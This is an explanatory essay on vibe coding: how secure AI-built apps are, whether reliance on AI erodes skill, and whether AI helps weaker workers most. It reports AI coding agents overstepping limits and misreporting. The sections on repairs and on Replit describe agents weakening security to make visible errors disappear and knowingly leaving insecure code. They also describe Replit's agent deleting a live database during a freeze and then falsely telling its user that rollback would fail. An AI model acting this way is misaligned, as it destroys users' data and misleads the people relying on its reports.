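Fawzy and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any of their six questions about the quality of AI-written code. The groups were neutral or inclined to agree that it is fragile, that it can look correct while hiding deeper problems, and that it is good enough for demonstrations but not for real use.

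The groups differed more in what they did about it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only people who said they never do were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the fault themselves. When asked how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that they sometimes give up on a fault because they can't understand the code, the median non-developer answered 4 and the median professional answered 2.

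Fawzy and colleagues call this a possible "perception–action gap", but other answers make it look smaller. The median person in each of the three groups disagreed that they run code without checking it first, and agreed that they test or review it carefully. But professionals may check by reading the code, while non-developers may click through the app and see that the buttons work. If so, the survey understates the difference between them. The answers were also self-reported, and people tend to exaggerate how careful they are. The grouping is slightly unreliable too, since 25 of the 96 people whose answers could be matched had described their experience differently four weeks earlier, although only one of them had moved between non-developer and professional.

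The shared awareness may also be shallow. The questions were about flaws in general, and someone can agree that AI-written code is often fragile without having heard of an access rule. That person has a reason to worry but doesn't know where to look for the flaws.

A follow-up analysis suggests that practice matters more than being a professional. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI reported checking more often. Once the researchers accounted for those hours and for people's use of AI tools, being a professional made no detectable difference. Expertise may still matter, because hours of unaided coding are a large part of what makes somebody an expert. Nearly half of the non-developers said they never code without AI.

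### An audit of 200 applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined the programs themselves in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub, a site where people publish code, for traces of Lovable and of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They kept 9,041 open-source applications that AI had started from scratch and in which it had written at least 90% of the code. Almost all were web applications, and 984 of those were live. The researchers audited a random sample of 200 of the live ones.

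AI auditors raise many false alarms, so how the researchers confirmed the flaws matters. Two AI agents, each using two sets of security instructions, produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and removed flaws that AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125. Another agent then traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried to demonstrate it with a harmless probe of the live site, which narrowed the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers independently reviewed these and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. Two outside security researchers also examined 20 of the applications without seeing the results, and found no flaws that the audit had missed.

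Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median among those was six. The researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity. The most common kind, broken access control, lets people see or do things they shouldn't be able to, and it affected 64% of the applications. Counting every program with at least one flaw is harsh on big programs, as it is on big spreadsheets, because bigger ones tend to have more flaws. The smallest applications averaged about two vulnerabilities each and the largest about twelve.

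More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) broke a security rule that the person building the app hadn't asked for and that often makes no visible difference to the app. One example is checking on the server, not just in the browser, that a user is allowed to do something. Non-programmers are unlikely to ask for this check or notice that it is missing.

Another 8.4% came from repairs in which the agent fixed a visible failure by weakening a protection. In one case, it dealt with a log-in error by adding another way to log in, with the password written into the code. Anyone who judges such a repair by running the app can miss the problem, because the app still runs. In another application, the log-in code never checked the password. A comment said to add that step later, and nobody had. The owner could log in with the right password and see nothing wrong, but a stranger who knew the owner's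 email address could have logged in with any password.

### Better prompts and tools

Deng and colleagues then tested what would have prevented these mistakes. They picked 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent to do the same job again. They ran each job three times under each of eight conditions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

| Condition | Runs in which the vulnerability came back |
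|---|---|
| Short request, mid-range model | 25.7% |
| Same request, weaker model | 39.5% |
| Same request, stronger model | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |

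Some of this is encouraging for novices, because saying that the code must be ready for production takes no expertise and cut the rate by more than half. The detailed request, which sounds most like an expert's, did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgement. A novice who copies somebody else's technical prompt might therefore do worse than one who asks plainly. The stronger model did no better than the mid-range one, so a more expensive subscription may not help much either.

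No condition eliminated all the vulnerabilities. In about a fifth of the runs where the vulnerability came back, the agent had explicitly identified the risk and written the insecure code anyway, often adding a warning or a comment instead of a fix. A comment doesn't help someone who never reads the code. The experiment also tracked only one known vulnerability per task, so an 11% rate doesn't mean 89% of the applications would be secure.

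### Is human-written software any better?

The audit had no comparison group of applications written by people, so it can't show whether vibe coding makes software less secure. Deng and colleagues list figures from OWASP, a web security non-profit, in which broken access control affects 3.74% of applications. They warn against comparing that directly with their own 64%, because the datasets differ so much in scope and method. Four AI audits of the source code will probably find far more than a routine scan would.

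Lovable argues that AI-generated code has the same categories of vulnerability as human-written code. That is probably true, but the number of vulnerabilities in each category could still differ. Michels and colleagues cite CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, which examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found 1.7 times as many issues per change when AI had co-written the code. CodeRabbit had to infer which changes involved AI, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

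Deng and colleagues also did not record how skilled the makers were. Many professional programmers use Claude Code, so some of the 182 flawed applications probably belong to people who could have found the flaws if they had looked. The audit is therefore good evidence that someone with expertise still needs to check these applications, but weak evidence that novices miss more than experts do. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) reviewed 142 studies and wrote only that experienced developers "may be able" to validate generated code and that users with little programming knowledge may have difficulty spotting its flaws.

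### An app that works and leaks

The access-rule problem in Lovable apps is listed in the public register of security flaws as CVE-2025-48757. It shows how each of the remaining tasks can go wrong while the app appears to work. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes how he found it in March 2025 while looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

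A typical Lovable app runs in the visitor's browser and requests data directly from a Supabase database, using a key that anyone can find in the page. The key is intentionally public because it only identifies the database, and row-level security rules are meant to protect the data. Without those rules, strangers can read, change or delete records, according to Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public*.

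When the maker of such an app logs in and opens their own profile, the page requests only the maker's row, and the database returns it. The screen looks the same whether or not the database would also return everyone else's rows. Palmer edited Linkable's request to fetch everything and got the email addresses of about 500 people.

There are four basic ways the maker could have left the rules:

| Access rules | What the maker sees | What a stranger can read |
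|---|---|---|
| Switched off | A working app | Every record |
| Switched on, with no policy written | An app with no data | Nothing |
| Switched on, with a policy that lets anyone read | A working app | Every record |
| Switched on, with a policy that lets users read their own rows | A working app | Nothing |

Running the app doesn't show its maker whether it is the safe working version or one of the two that leak. A maker who switches on the rules before writing a policy will see the app stop working. They may mistakenly blame the rules and switch them off again, which will seem to fix the app.

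To find the leak, someone has to send a request that the app itself never sends, without logging in, which is easy for a person who knows to try it. Palmer and a colleague wrote a script that tested the home pages of 1,645 apps in Lovable's own showcase this way, and 170 of them (10.3%) had inadequate rules. The script checked only home pages, so it may have missed other apps with the same problem.

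Lovable introduced a security scan in April 2025, but Palmer says it checked only whether a policy existed, so it would have passed an app whose policy let anyone read everything. A month later, he tried Linkable again. The rules now seemed to work for logged-in users, but when he removed the part of the request that identified him as logged in, he could read the data again. He could also add a record that marked him as having paid.

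According to Palmer, a Lovable employee was maintaining Linkable by then, so a lack of programming skill isn't the whole explanation. In *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, says the odds of letting users connect directly to a database and getting it right are "extremely low". Lovable has had trouble with access control in its own platform too. One such fault stayed open for 48 days after the company closed a report about it, according to *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* (The Next Web, 2026).

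To recover from a leak like Linkable's, the maker has to find every exposed table, write a correct policy for each, replace any secret keys that strangers could have copied, and tell the people whose data leaked. The register entry for the flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also records that Lovable disputes the entry, again on the grounds that protecting an app's data is the customer's responsibility.

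In April 2025, Albergotti reports, Lovable told users that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", but in the same thread suggested a human security review for sensitive data. Lovable's checks have improved a lot since then. It now has a setting that prevents anyone from publishing an app with unresolved critical findings, which is on by default in new Enterprise workspaces. Enterprise customers are probably the most likely to employ someone who understands the findings.

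### Who was able to make the repair?

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to Lovable's troubles by saying that nobody could expect novice developers to audit low-level security settings. Two months later, Replit's agent deleted a customer's database.

Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's agent in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze, when it wasn't supposed to change anything. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, which the software engineer Vanlightly describes as going against the agent's advice. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, said that a rollback included database changes.

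Lemkin got his data back without writing any code, but only because he doubted what the agent told him. Another user might have believed it and started again. He told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim straight away. The magazine calls him both a software engineer and an entrepreneur, so it's hard to say whether he counts as a non-programmer.

To prevent a repeat, Replit began to separate an app's development database from the live one its customers use, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Professional teams have kept development and live databases apart for decades because they assume somebody will eventually make a mistake. A newcomer who has never lost a database has little reason to ask for this separation.

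The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, said he hadn't written "a single line of code" for it, though he may have been able to. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site's Supabase database had no row-level security (*Hacking Moltbook*). Anyone could read private messages, 35,000 email addresses, and the keys needed to take over any account.

The repair took four rounds and about three hours. The first two fixes each protected some of the tables. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit every post on the site. After Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found more exposed tables, one with more than 29,000 email addresses. Someone working alone might well have stopped after the first fix, since the site was running and the reported problem was gone.

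Few makers get that kind of help. Michels and colleagues describe Enrichlead, a paid service that a non-technical founder advertised in March 2025 as having no hand-written code. Within two days, attackers had overrun it using exposed keys and an easily bypassed paywall, and the founder soon shut it down. Albergotti quotes a vibe coder who was under attack that same month: "I'm not technical so this is taking me longer than usual to figure out".

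### Programs that would otherwise not exist

These incidents made the news because they went badly. Defenders of vibe coding can fairly reply that most vibe-coded programs do little harm and that many would not exist otherwise. Fawzy and colleagues asked whether vibe coding lets people build software they could not have built without it. The median answer was 5 out of 5, the strongest agreement, among non-developers and 3 among professionals.

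Much of what non-developers build is also low-stakes. In the same survey, 65% of them used vibe coding for hobbies or creative projects and 28% for work. Only 17% used it for software that goes into production at work, half the share among professionals. A script that renames holiday photos, for example, has no access rules to get wrong. Even among the web applications they collected, Deng and colleagues found a working public address for only 11%, so strangers probably can't reach most of the rest.

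Counts of exposed apps can support either side. Michels and colleagues cite a security firm, RedAccess, that found about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Replit and two similar services. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive company data, which is a low rate (1.3%) but still a large number.

Spreadsheets are probably the best precedent for those who defend letting non-programmers build software. Roughly nine in ten spreadsheets contain errors, about the same as the share of the vibe-coded applications that had vulnerabilities, yet hardly anyone thinks offices should have left all calculations to programmers. Most of the errors are small, and without spreadsheets people would often have used a pocket calculator or guessed.

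The comparison fails when an app holds other people's data, because it covers only whether the maker is better off. Someone who makes a mistake in their household budget mostly hurts themselves, and can decide whether the convenience is worth the risk. The people whose email addresses Moltbook exposed didn't get to make that decision. The alternative to a badly made app might have been no app, in which case their addresses would not have leaked.

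An app can also become risky without looking any different. A restaurant owner might build a booking page for a few friends, then share it with customers, and a year later have thousands of phone numbers in it. Albergotti suggests that companies such as Lovable should keep apps in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage they can do, until the maker chooses to take them out to start a business. This would make the apps less useful, but it would give makers a clear point at which to have someone check the access rules.

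## Does relying on automation wear away the skill needed to check it?

Most people who can check an app's access rules learned how by writing such rules themselves. Now that software writes them, experts could lose the skill, or learners might never gain it. People who still have the skill might also put less effort into checking while the tool is on. All three problems can lead to missed errors, but each would need different evidence to establish.

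| Effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| An expert loses the skill | The expert does worse without the tool than before getting it, and is still worse some time after giving it up. Similar people who never had the tool don't decline. |
| A learner never gains the skill | Researchers assign learners at random, and those who practised with the tool do worse on a later test without it. |
| Someone works less hard | Attention or accuracy drops while the tool is on, or while the person expects its help, and recovers soon after the tool is gone. |

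### Polish doctors on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence about experts. During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

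In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The software turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184 of the 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

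A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of several other things that changed that winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference. A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

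Luck could also have contributed. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

Another figure in the study makes it less likely that lost skill is the whole explanation. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it. Such software raised detection in most randomised trials, so either the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had got worse by enough to cancel out the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the latter, and suggest that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group had already come to rely on it.

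Even if the AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues make a similar point when they argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have drifted for unrelated reasons. They explain the fall by saying that people who get used to such support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. That describes reduced effort better than lost ability. In a reply to critics, they called their work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

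### After the software was gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for a lasting loss of skill. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

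| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed detectably better or worse after the AI than before it. The trial can't rule out a modest loss, because its margins of error allow for a fall of up to about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp. The fall in the Polish study was 31% on the same scale, so a loss that large looks unlikely here, although the two studies counted different things.

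Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If they are right, the Polish study found reduced effort rather than lost skill. But the Norwegian trial had no comparison group either. Its inexperienced doctors began their last phase about 17 months after their first, on average, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

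There is more direct evidence that people look less carefully while a tool is on. Both studies cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance during colonoscopies when AI was marking polyps. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors who look less closely when using AI may spend the attention they save on other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. They want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule practice with it off, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. The Polish data don't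 show whether the doctors got better at anything else.

Skills probably do fade after much longer disuse. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This fits the evidence from pilots, who could still fly by hand but had trouble with navigation methods they no longer practised. The same article reports that 77% of US physicians in a survey worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but this figure doesn't show whether they had lost any.

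### School students with a chatbot

Researchers can study learners more rigorously, because they can decide at random who gets the tool. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the students had an ordinary mathematics lesson, practised on problems, and then took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

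One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a version with hidden instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints instead of answers. The researchers also supplied this version with the correct solutions.

During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and students with the guided version scored 127% higher. On the exam, the ordinary chatbot's users scored 17% lower than the textbook group, and the guided version's users scored about the same as that group. A school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both tools very successful.

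Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that most users of the ordinary chatbot just asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. The guided version gave hints and also had the right answers, so the experiment can't separate the harm of copying from the harm of copying mistakes. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove the problem of copied mistakes but might make copying more tempting.

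The students with the ordinary chatbot thought they had learned as much as everyone else. Those with the guided version thought they had done better on the exam than the others, but they hadn't. So people who are failing to acquire a skill may not notice, which gives them little reason to change how they study.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the skills a programmer needs to check code. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the work on an Anthropic fellowship. The result goes against the company's commercial interest because Anthropic sells AI coding tools.

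The study's 52 participants had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps Python programs do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All could read instructions and search the web, and a random half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write a full, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how Trio works, what pieces of code do, and why some code fails.

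The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The largest difference was in debugging, the skill most useful for checking an AI system's code. People with AI were only about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI didn't.

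Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to fix errors themselves. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. To fix some of these errors, people had to work out how Trio behaves, which the quiz tested.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
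|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

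People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, and took little longer than those who had the AI write everything. People who relied on it to check their code did worst. These results are suggestive, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway, and those who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling from the start.

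More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the study mostly covered experienced programmers learning a new tool, and we can infer little from it about complete beginners. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and paid a flat fee of $150, so participants had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a job that required it. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and a programmer who used Trio for a month might catch up.

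Unlike the Turkish students, these participants had some idea of what they had missed. Those who had AI gave their own learning lower ratings than the other participants gave theirs, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Experienced programmers are probably better at telling whether they understand a library than fifteen-year-olds are at telling whether they understand a new topic in mathematics.

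### People who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 210 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A random half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that half scored 6.3 percentage points higher, against a baseline of 56.3%, and they were still ahead a week later.

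About 31% of the students who were allowed AI didn't use it, so the benefit to those who did may have been larger. But students who had been allowed AI broke the rules more often during the test, and cheating might explain some of their advantage.

The way students used the tool probably explains much of the difference from the results in Turkey. Among those allowed AI, 44% used it to explain difficult ideas and only 16% to draft text. They spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. A student who asks AI what an enzyme does still has to write the essay, whereas students in the mathematics lessons who got an answer from the chatbot skipped the exercise, which was to work out the answer.

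Field evidence also suggests that inexperienced employees keep some of what they learn from AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose software suggested replies during live conversations. When the software went down, agents who had been using it kept some of their productivity gains. Less experienced agents also seemed to have picked up ways of communicating from stronger colleagues. Seeing how each customer reacted may have helped agents learn.

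This evidence comes from one firm, and the outages were a less reliable test than a planned experiment. The measure was problems resolved per hour, and an agent can get faster at resolving ordinary problems without getting better at spotting a wrong suggestion, which is the skill that matters for the paradox.

Professionals also often say they learn from AI. Some of the 331 Microsoft developers surveyed for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) described learning new skills with it, and 36.9% described doing work they couldn't do before. They may be right, but the Turkish students also thought they had learned, so these reports may not be reliable.

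The benefits of automation may go mainly to people who were already doing well. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) cites observational research in which generative AI sped up capable beginning programmers but made things worse for struggling ones, who often overestimated how well they had done. If that pattern is common, the learners who most want the tool's help are also the most likely to fail to develop the skill to check it.

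### Who will train the next experts?

People now have the same worry about AI that Bainbridge reported about later generations of plant operators. Today's senior programmers, lawyers and doctors learned by doing routine work, much of which AI can now do. Their successors may do less of that work, and so may be worse at checking it when AI does it.

Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026), in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, studied this question among system administrators, the people who keep an organisation's servers and networks running. Administrators traditionally start with small fixes and learn from what breaks. The researchers interviewed 14 IT professionals with 2 to 15 years' experience who used AI at work. One who described himself as "not a programmer" was building bots in programming languages he didn't know. Several said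 AI was like having a teacher beside them. But they also said that complex work still needed human judgement, and one warned that people who didn't understand the fundamentals couldn't tell whether an answer was right.

Some of the interviewees noticed interns who seemed not to understand basic concepts. This is weak evidence, because the researchers didn't test any interns or compare them with interns from ten years ago, and experienced staff have probably always thought interns knew too little. Abou Khamis and colleagues leave open how future administrators will learn to judge AI output.

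Little of the long-run argument has been measured. Experiments have found that some learners do worse without AI after practicing with it briefly, for up to 35 minutes in the case of the programmers and for part of each 90-minute session in the case of the school students. These experiments did not measure the effects of using AI throughout a career. The Norwegian trial followed people for longer, and its seven inexperienced doctors showed no detectable loss of skill after using AI. But each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so it can't show what happens to someone who trains with AI from the first day.

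The rest of the argument is a prediction. It depends on small gaps in learning adding up over the years, trainees not filling them later, employers not finding other ways to teach, and checking still taking the same skills when today's trainees are in charge. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the study of accountants, told Lenharo that future programmers "may not understand the foundations of coding that well at all" without hands-on experience. That is a reasonable guess, but he has no data on those programmers yet.

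*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to settle. Controlled trials can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. Records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what they learn. A fall in junior hiring would mean fewer people could learn on the job, but it might have nothing to do with AI, and it wouldn't show how much the remaining recruits were learning. A better test would compare people who trained before the tools arrived with people who trained after, giving both groups the same faulty AI output to check at the same stage of their careers.

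Employers may underinvest in training even if they accept that relying on automation erodes the skill needed to check it. A firm that makes its juniors do some work by hand gets slower work from them now, and a competitor can hire them once they are skilled. Airlines have the same incentive, but regulators require their pilots to keep practising. A software company can let its juniors use AI for everything, and may not find out what they failed to learn until its senior staff have left.

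## Does AI help the least skilled most?

Researchers have studied many workplaces where the employer gave everyone the same AI tool, and the weakest workers usually gained most. This is the best evidence against the automation paradox, because if people need skill to use AI well, the weakest workers should gain least.

### The same tool for weak and strong workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the customer support study in which agents kept some of their gains during outages. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by chat for an American company that sells business software. Their AI assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and they could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. The company could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got the assistant months apart in late 2020 and early 2021.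 The researchers compared agents who had it with those who didn't.

Customer support agents with the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change and did slightly worse on resolution rates and customer ratings. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. Managers chose who got it first, which could have biased the comparison, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar effects in a small randomised pilot.

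They think the assistant worked by spreading good practice. Its makers had trained it on the company's chats and given extra weight to those of the best agents. Weak agents therefore got suggestions based on what strong agents would have said, and strong agents had little to learn from these suggestions.

In 2023, Noy and Zhang reported the same pattern for writing. In their experiment, about 450 professionals did writing tasks, some with ChatGPT. Those who had it finished faster and wrote better, and the quality of work improved most among people who had done worst on an initial task. Crowston and Bolici note in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* that most participants seem to have used ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since hardly anyone still doubts that a language model can draft a competent business document.

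*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment at Alibaba that randomly assigned an AI assistant to customer service agents. Weaker agents again gained most. The top fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more customers coming back with the same problem. The tool seems to have disrupted how these agents switched between the several chats they were handling at once. Blind trust in the AI probably wasn't the cause, because they used it less than other agents and followed it less closely.

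Across all agents, the Alibaba assistant raised customers' ratings but had no significant effect on how many customers returned with the same problem within three days. Ratings by people who can't easily judge the work may therefore overstate how much AI has improved it.

Employees at these workplaces didn't have to pay for the tools, so their uptake also provides some evidence about who wants the help. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment at Microsoft in which junior developers were more likely to take up an AI coding tool. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites another study of programmers in which only the juniors' output rose significantly. This was because senior developers used the tool less, not because they got less out of it. So less experienced people seem keener to use AI, as the paradox assumes, and in these cases their enthusiasm was justified.

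People can produce better work with AI without becoming more skilled. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave adults with more and less education the same business problem. AI closed about three quarters of the gap between the two groups, but a gap remained when both groups did a follow-up exercise without it.

### Non-specialists treating strokes

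Studies in medicine, where the stakes are higher than in customer support, have found similar gains. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 physicians in China on real cases of suspected stroke. For each case, the physicians either chose a treatment (a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to remove the clot, or standard medical care) or decided that the patient wasn't having this kind of stroke. For a random selection of the cases, they also saw a recommendation from a language model that worked through the clinical guidelines in steps.

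Junior physicians who didn't specialise in stroke chose the right treatment 60.0% of the time without the model and 84.6% with it. With the model, they did better than junior specialists working without it, who were right 66.7% of the time. Senior non-specialists improved from 66.7% to 85.0% with the model. Expert specialists showed no clear gain, probably because they had little room to improve.

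The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Yan and colleagues write that a single physician judged each case. The study had only 161 cases, but its margins of error are as narrow as one would expect from about 2,000 decisions. It also excluded patients with incomplete information, whom a junior doctor in an emergency department would have to treat.

### When deferring is the better policy

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) recorded what doctors did when they disagreed with an AI system. Thirteen ear, nose and throat doctors judged whether each of 100 eardrum photographs showed a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they did it again with the AI system's answers in front of them. The system alone was right on 95 of the 100.

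| Doctors | Right without AI | Right with AI | Right when they rejected the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 11 of 26 |
| 5 senior trainees | 65.0% | 93.8% | 14 of 30 |
| 5 junior trainees | 54.4% | 86.6% | 8 of 48 |

(The last column covers cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis had differed from the AI's.)

Over the 1,300 readings, the doctors corrected 384 of their initial errors and got 46 wrong that they had first got right. The AI may have caused 13 of those 46 new errors. In the other 33, the doctor's first diagnosis had matched the AI's, so the AI can't have caused the change. The doctors had probably just read the same picture differently three months later.

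A doctor who copied the AI every time would have scored 95%, higher than any of the three groups scored. The junior trainees lost the most by sticking to their own answers when the AI disagreed. They were right in only 8 of those 48 cases, while the published counts imply that the AI was right in at least 32.

Deferring to the tool is the better policy whenever the tool is right more often than the user in the cases where they disagree. Users can defer without judging individual answers, so the policy suits people who can't judge them. It can also be hard to do better by checking the answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, though most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's.

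However, the user has to know how reliable the tool is on the cases at hand, and novices can rarely work that out. The 95% in the ear study may be higher than an ordinary clinic would see. Yi and colleagues used only pictures on which two specialists had agreed, which probably removed the hardest ones, and the pictures came from the same hospital as the system's training data. Deferring to the tool would have worked less well in the aneurysm study, where the product raised a false alarm on half the scans. If a doctor always defers, there are also no disagreements that might reveal a decline in the tool's accuracy, so somebody else has to keep measuring it.

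### Extending expertise to more people

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2024 that AI could let more people do work now reserved for highly trained professionals. His main precedent is the nurse practitioner, an American nurse with extra training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. Autor thinks AI could similarly guide people with moderate training through decisions in medicine, law or software, which would make expert services cheaper and create better jobs for people without elite qualifications.

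The stroke study is close to what Autor has in mind, since it helped non-specialists make decisions that normally need a specialist. But he doesn't claim AI can replace training altogether. He compares it to a nail gun, which saves a roofer a lot of time but is dangerous in the hands of an amateur. His argument therefore supports giving AI to a junior doctor more than giving an app builder to a restaurant owner who has never heard of access rules.

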